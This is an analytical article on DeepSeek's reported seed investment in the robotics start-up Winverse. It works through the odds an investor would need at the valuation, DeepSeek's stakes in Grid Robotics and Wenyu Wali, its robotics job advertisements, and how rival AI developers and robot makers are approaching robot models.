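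Winverse's seed money might last a year or two, and it would then need a larger round to pay for robots and computing. If investors had become more cautious by then, it might have to accept a lower valuation even if its research had gone well.

### The odds an investor would need

A calculation shows how much success the $400 million valuation assumes. Suppose an investor pays $30 million for 7.5% of Winverse (30 ÷ 400) and buys no more shares. That percentage shrinks each time the company issues new shares to raise money. If new investors get 13% of the company in each of five rounds, the first investor keeps 0.87⁵, or about half, of the original percentage, which leaves about 3.75%.

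If Winverse ends up worth $10 billion, that stake is worth $375 million. Assume that in every other case the investor gets nothing back. To break even on average, the chance of success must satisfy:

probability × $375 million = $30 million

The answer is 8%, or about one in twelve. The required probability changes with the final value of the company:

| Final value of Winverse | Value of a 3.75% stake | Probability needed to break even |
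|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $75 million | 40% |
| $5 billion | $187.5 million | 16% |
| $10 billion | $375 million | 8% |
| $20 billion | $750 million | 4% |

These probabilities depend on the entry price. At the $200 million reported for Yu Tao's company, the investor would need only a 4% chance of a $10 billion outcome. The size of the investment doesn't change the probabilities, because $60 million would buy twice the stake.

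The break-even probability of 8% assumes that the investor only needs its money back and that Winverse either succeeds or becomes worthless. If the $30 million could earn 10% a year elsewhere, it would grow to about $53 million in six years, and the investor would need a 14% probability of success to match that. But start-ups often end up somewhere between success and failure. If there were also a 25% chance that a larger company bought Winverse and the investor just got its $30 million back, the break-even probability would fall from 8% to 6%.

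To find 8% plausible, an investor would have to believe that Winverse is much more promising than the typical company in the field, on the strength of a founder whose best-known work is in image recognition. Physical Intelligence passed a $10 billion valuation about two years after its founding, and Skild did so before it had much revenue. Of the Chinese companies discussed here, only Unitree, which sells robots at a profit, has clearly passed $10 billion, though AgiBot is close. Hundreds of others have raised money, but most are too young to count as failures. Even if Winverse reached that valuation, the investor would still have to find someone to buy the shares.

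An ordinary venture capital fund can profit only from its shares. DeepSeek is a *strategic investor*, meaning it also expects some benefit to its own business, so it can accept worse odds. If it valued what it would learn from Winverse at $15 million, the shares would have to return only the other $15 million on average, and the required chance of a $10 billion outcome would fall from 8% to 4%.

That benefit could easily be larger if Winverse is working on making models faster. Suppose DeepSeek spends 80 billion yuan of its second round on chips and data centres. A method that saved 0.25% of that would be worth 200 million yuan, or about $30 million, enough to pay for the whole stake. But DeepSeek would need the right to use the method, which it could perhaps buy as a customer without owning shares.

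An early stake might also make it easier for DeepSeek to buy Winverse later, or to hire its researchers if it closed. The drawback for Winverse is that DeepSeek's rivals may hesitate to buy models from a company DeepSeek partly owns, and those rivals include several of the large technology companies that Hu reportedly hoped to sell to.

The other investors in the round would pay the same price per share without getting most of these benefits. If DeepSeek agreed to $400 million partly because of what Winverse could do for DeepSeek's models, the figure overstates what Winverse is worth to anyone else.

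## October to December 2026: what followed the report

Eight weeks after Bloomberg's story, nobody had confirmed that the Winverse round had closed. On 7 December 2026 an article on 凤凰网科技, crediting Bloomberg, still described DeepSeek as planning to lead the round and gave no new details about the terms.

Other outlets had used stronger wording a few days earlier. *DeepSeek、Kimi同时出手，国产AI下一个大动作来了* (凤凰网, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times report of 4 December, says DeepSeek reportedly led the round. The technology site DoNews made much the same claim on 2 December in *DeepSeek 被曝小规模招聘具身智能人才* (2026). Neither article gives a closing date or an amount, so both are probably loose retellings of the October story, though the Financial Times may have had its own sources.

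No company registration has surfaced showing DeepSeek as a shareholder in Winverse, but this is only weak evidence that the deal failed or stalled. Chinese companies have to register new shareholders, and commercial services such as Qichacha (企查查) publish the changes. Reporters found another of DeepSeek's investments that way within four days. However, start-ups that raise money in dollars often set up a holding company in a place like the Cayman Islands, where the list of shareholders is private. Seed rounds also commonly take a couple of months to close.

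### Grid Robotics

In October rumours also linked DeepSeek to Yu Tao's start-up, Grid Robotics (理格万物). By December there was better evidence for this investment than for the one in Winverse. 凤凰网 states without qualification that DeepSeek joined Grid's first round in October, but uses "reportedly" for the Winverse deal in the same sentence. 凤凰网科技 makes a similar distinction. Neither cites a statement from DeepSeek or Grid.

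Yu worked on reinforcement learning in Tencent AI Lab's Juewu team, which is known for AI that plays video games. Yu then led the team at the robot maker LimX Dynamics that built LimX-WBT, a system for *whole-body control*, which means moving all of a robot's joints together so it can work without falling over.

Software can't control a humanoid's arms separately from the rest of its body. Suppose a 60 kg robot stands with its weight directly over its ankles and then holds a 3 kg box 50 cm in front of them. The box alone moves the combined centre of mass forward by (3 × 50) ÷ (60 + 3) ≈ 2.4 cm, and the outstretched arms move it further, so the hips have to shift back to keep the robot balanced. A whole-body controller makes such corrections many times a second, while slower software decides where the box should go. Some developers call the controller "System 0", because it sits beneath the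 planner and the model that produces the arm movements.

General-purpose models are still far too slow to replace that layer, as the Galbot Team's walking test showed. Yu's experience is therefore in an area where a specialist has a clear advantage, while a company that makes robot "brains" has to compete directly with Astra. But henry writes that Yu's start-up, Grid, aims to combine language models with robots, so it may not be selling controllers.

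Grid's two rounds reportedly valued it at $70 million and $200 million, but neither figure has been confirmed. If DeepSeek bought at the lower valuation, it paid $700,000 for each 1% of Grid, compared with $4 million for each 1% of Winverse.

Accounts differ on which start-up DeepSeek backed first. On 13 October 虎嗅网 called the Winverse round the first seed round DeepSeek had led. DoNews reports talk among investors that Yu's company was DeepSeek's first investment in a private robotics company. Both could be right, because joining a round is different from leading one. If the Winverse round is still open, Grid is the first robot start-up in which DeepSeek is known to have completed an investment. Nobody has published the date of either agreement, and the order in which the stories leaked is weak evidence of the order in which DeepSeek decided to invest.

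### Wenyu Wali and the price of 1.25%

On 3 December DeepSeek became a shareholder in Shanghai Wenyu Wali Technology (温宇瓦力), founded on 31 August. 凤凰网科技, citing Qichacha, reports that DeepSeek subscribed 13,789 yuan of registered capital, about $2,000, for 1.2512% of the company.

DeepSeek almost certainly paid far more than that. *Registered capital* is the sum that shareholders formally commit to a company, and each shareholder's part of it usually determines their stake. Investors in a start-up normally pay much more than their part of the registered capital, and the company puts the excess into a reserve. If 13,789 yuan had been the full price, all of Wenyu Wali would have been worth 1.1 million yuan, or about $163,000, which is too little to interest several investment funds.

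A company's registered capital can rise by far less than its investors pay. DeepSeek's own second funding round added about 3.47 million yuan to its registered capital, while the investors reportedly paid 105.5 billion yuan, some 30,000 times as much.

Nobody has published a valuation for Wenyu Wali, so the price of DeepSeek's stake is unknown. It would vary as follows:

| Wenyu Wali's value after the investment | Cost of 1.2512% |
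|---|---|
| $20 million | $250,000 |
| $100 million | $1.25 million |
| $400 million | $5 million |

Judging by the register, DeepSeek looks like a minor participant here, whereas it would set the price at Winverse. Registered capital rose from 1 million yuan to about 1.1 million, according to ITBear's *深度求索关联公司投资温宇瓦力 同步新增多模态岗位* (2026). The exact new figure is 1,102,041 yuan, so the new shares make up 9.26% of the company. DeepSeek took about 13.5% of the new shares (13,789 ÷ 102,041), and other new shareholders took the rest. These include Centurium Capital, a private equity firm, according to the Securities Times' notice of the change.

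Little else is known about Wenyu Wali. It has no public website. Its registered activities include AI software, data services and the development and sale of robots, but Chinese companies often register a wide range of activities in case they need them later.

Wenyu Wali is unlikely to be Winverse under a Chinese name, although both date from 2026. Wenyu Wali's controlling shareholder is He Mu, who holds 45.37%, and its legal representative is Luo Kun. No report of the registration mentions Hu Han. A stake of 1.25% would be very small for a lead investor. 凤凰网科技 lists Wenyu Wali and Winverse as separate companies.

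### DeepSeek advertises for robotics researchers

Rumours that DeepSeek was hiring for robotics began in mid-November. DoNews, citing the investment news service 投资界, reports that a headhunter said the jobs involved robot bodies as well as models. One applicant had the impression that DeepSeek wanted people who had trained models on a large scale. Another headhunter said that recruits in the field were mostly interns, new graduates and others from strong universities.

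DeepSeek's website had no such jobs at first. 第一财经 reported on the evening of 1 December that they had appeared. There were two, according to the Securities Times' *DeepSeek，再投一家机器人公司* (2026):

- **Multimodal understanding researcher (data/algorithms/embodied AI).** ITBear describes the work as training general robot agents based on large models. The researcher would improve their performance in simulation and on real robots, make them respond faster, and decide how to collect robot data.
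- **Agent data strategy engineer (chips/security/games/embodied AI and others).** Applicants for the robotics part have to understand robot data, model training and robot control. They should be able to find the cause of a problem from a simulation or a real robot's results, and then improve the model.

Global Times' *Giving AI models bodies* (2026) lists the second set of requirements under the researcher's job instead. The two advertisements may share some wording. Either way, DeepSeek was looking for people who could work with real robots, which none of its published research had required.

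According to press descriptions, neither advertised job involves designing motors, hands or frames. The headhunter's remark about robot bodies is the only evidence that DeepSeek wants hardware engineers. The headhunter may have been wrong, or may have meant jobs that DeepSeek is filling privately. Developers of large models usually leave hardware to partners, as the Securities Times points out, and DeepSeek already has an agreement with Unitree.

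The job titles suggest a modest start. Robotics is one of three specialisms in the first and one of at least four in the second, so the new staff would apparently join existing work on images and agents instead of forming a separate robotics department. DoNews reports that a version of the researcher's job on DeepSeek's site in October already included giving models the ability to understand the physical world. Global Times paraphrases the December version as covering both understanding and changing that world.

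### What a DeepSeek team would mean for Winverse

By December DeepSeek was both building its own team and investing in other people's, at least on a small scale.

The two can support each other. A company without robotics specialists can't easily judge a start-up's results or connect its own models to them. Even five or ten people who had trained a robot model would help DeepSeek learn more from its investments and notice if a founder's demonstration was less impressive than it looked.

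The advertisements are awkward for Winverse, though, because a start-up making robot models would also need people to collect data, train models and test them on machines. If Winverse is instead trying to make large models run faster, the work still overlaps, because the researcher at DeepSeek would also work on response times. Hu would have to decide how much to show an investor that might build the same thing.

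Recruitment could be another source of friction. DeepSeek made its own investors promise not to hire its employees. Winverse would have good reason to ask DeepSeek for the same promise, since a small company can lose most of its value if two or three researchers leave. No report mentions such a clause in the Winverse deal.

The hiring does not show what happened to the Winverse deal, because DeepSeek would need robotics staff to work with Hu's company and would need them even more if the talks had broken down. The small stake in Wenyu Wali could be one of several inexpensive investments alongside a larger one in Winverse, or DeepSeek could have decided to keep the main work in-house and buy only small stakes elsewhere.

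There is also a commercial reason to develop robot control internally. Tian Feng, a former head of the AI company SenseTime's industry research institute, told Global Times that chatbot traffic has levelled off and that the physical world will be the next large consumer of tokens. In the Galbot Team's tests, Astra used an average of about 23 million tokens for each attempt at a RoboDojo task. A developer that charges by the token benefits much more if robots keep consulting its large model than if a start-up's small model runs on the robot and rarely needs the large one. On this reasoning, DeepSeek would want Winverse's technology to work with DeepSeek's models rather than replace them.

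DeepSeek's main difficulty would be collecting data. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told the same newspaper that companies that are used to cheap text from the internet have not yet adjusted to the slow, expensive work of recording robots. DeepSeek can afford the equipment, but its advertisements suggest that it is still deciding what to record.

### What other AI developers are doing

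DeepSeek's rivals have chosen different mixtures of hiring, investing and partnership. Most of the details in the table come from henry and Global Times.

| Developer | Own robotics work | Links with other companies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Advertising for work on models, data and control | Shares in Unitree and Wenyu Wali; reported stake in Grid; Winverse unconfirmed |
| Moonshot | Small team, hiring mainly through referrals | — |
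| MiniMax | Advertising for work on a robot "brain" | — |
| Zhipu | Reportedly looking for researchers | Joint venture with the automation company Topstar |
| OpenAI | Robotics team; hiring for hardware | Earlier investments in the robot makers 1X and Figure |
| Anthropic | Tests with a robot arm and a robot dog | Talks to buy Physical Intelligence, which failed |

Moonshot began earlier than DeepSeek. Its recruiters were already calling employees of robotics companies in September, according to henry. Some of its researchers also work on robots part-time. It prefers candidates who have deployed real robots over specialists in language models, which is nearly the opposite of what DeepSeek's applicant described. Moonshot may already have enough people who can train large models, or it may expect practical robotics experience to be harder to find.

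MiniMax's job advertisement is narrower than DeepSeek's. The engineer it seeks would help a model understand space from images, video and language, divide a person's request into steps, and change the plan when something goes wrong. Planners such as Google's Gemini Robotics ER perform these tasks. On 4 December MiniMax's shares rose by almost 30% at one point, after its new M4 model won praise for three-dimensional modelling. 凤凰网 cautions that a model can be good at such modelling without being able to direct a robot through a complicated task.

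Zhipu and Topstar set up their joint venture, 矩阵智拓, to develop robot models. The venture gives Zhipu a formal say in the work, which a minority stake in Winverse would not automatically give DeepSeek.

OpenAI appears to be going furthest into hardware. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in 2026 that it had restarted its robotics programme. The team that made the video generator Sora joined the programme, under Aditya Ramesh, who had worked on Sora and on simulating the physical world. OpenAI is also recruiting engineers to design actuators, the motorised units that move a robot's joints, which suggests that it wants to do more than supply software.

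OpenAI's approach to models may matter more for Winverse. Boris Power, its head of applied research, has described using *distillation* to transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller, faster model suited to a particular task. This could remove much of the delay and cost that protect specialised robot models from competition by large models. Suppose a large model takes three seconds to choose each movement and succeeds nine times out of ten. Developers could record its successful attempts overnight and train a small model to choose the same movements in a fraction of a second. The small model would still lack a sense of touch if the recordings contained only images, and distillation can't transfer abilities the large model lacks. Power outlined the idea in conversation, which doesn't demonstrate that it works.

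A large developer can also try to buy a specialist outright, as Anthropic did in the spring with its failed approach to Physical Intelligence. According to henry, Anthropic suggests in *When AI builds itself* that robotics could advance soon after AI begins to improve itself. In May, Liang also put self-improving AI before advances in robotics.

凤凰网 reports that in October Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, praised GPT-6, a competitor to DeepSeek's models, saying it had brought breakthroughs in how robots plan tasks and find their way around. Unitree has a memorandum with DeepSeek, but it leaves Unitree free to use whichever model works best.

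### Robot makers build their own models

The companies that might buy from Winverse are also developing models. The Securities Times lists several:

- Unitree planned to spend almost half of the money from its listing on model research, including both VLAs and models that combine world prediction with action.
- AgiBot released two models in October, one for physical work and another for conversation, facial expressions and gestures.
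- X Square Robot released WALL-OSS-1.0 at the end of November. It says the model can carry out some unfamiliar tasks without demonstrations or extra training.
- DEEP Robotics (云深处科技), another Chinese robot maker, wants to raise 2.503 billion yuan in its own listing and spend about 90% of it on the robot's "brain" and related infrastructure.

DEEP Robotics's budget alone would be about $334 million, more than three times the most Winverse is reported to be raising. Robot makers can also collect data on their own machines.

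The market for humanoid robots is still small. Companies worldwide shipped 49,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, worth $1.5 billion in all, or about $31,000 each, according to a Chinese study cited by Global Times. If a tenth of that total had gone to independent developers of robot models, they would have earned $150 million between them. Many humanoid makers are already building their own models and would need a reason to pay for Winverse's, though Winverse could also sell to makers of industrial arms and other machines.
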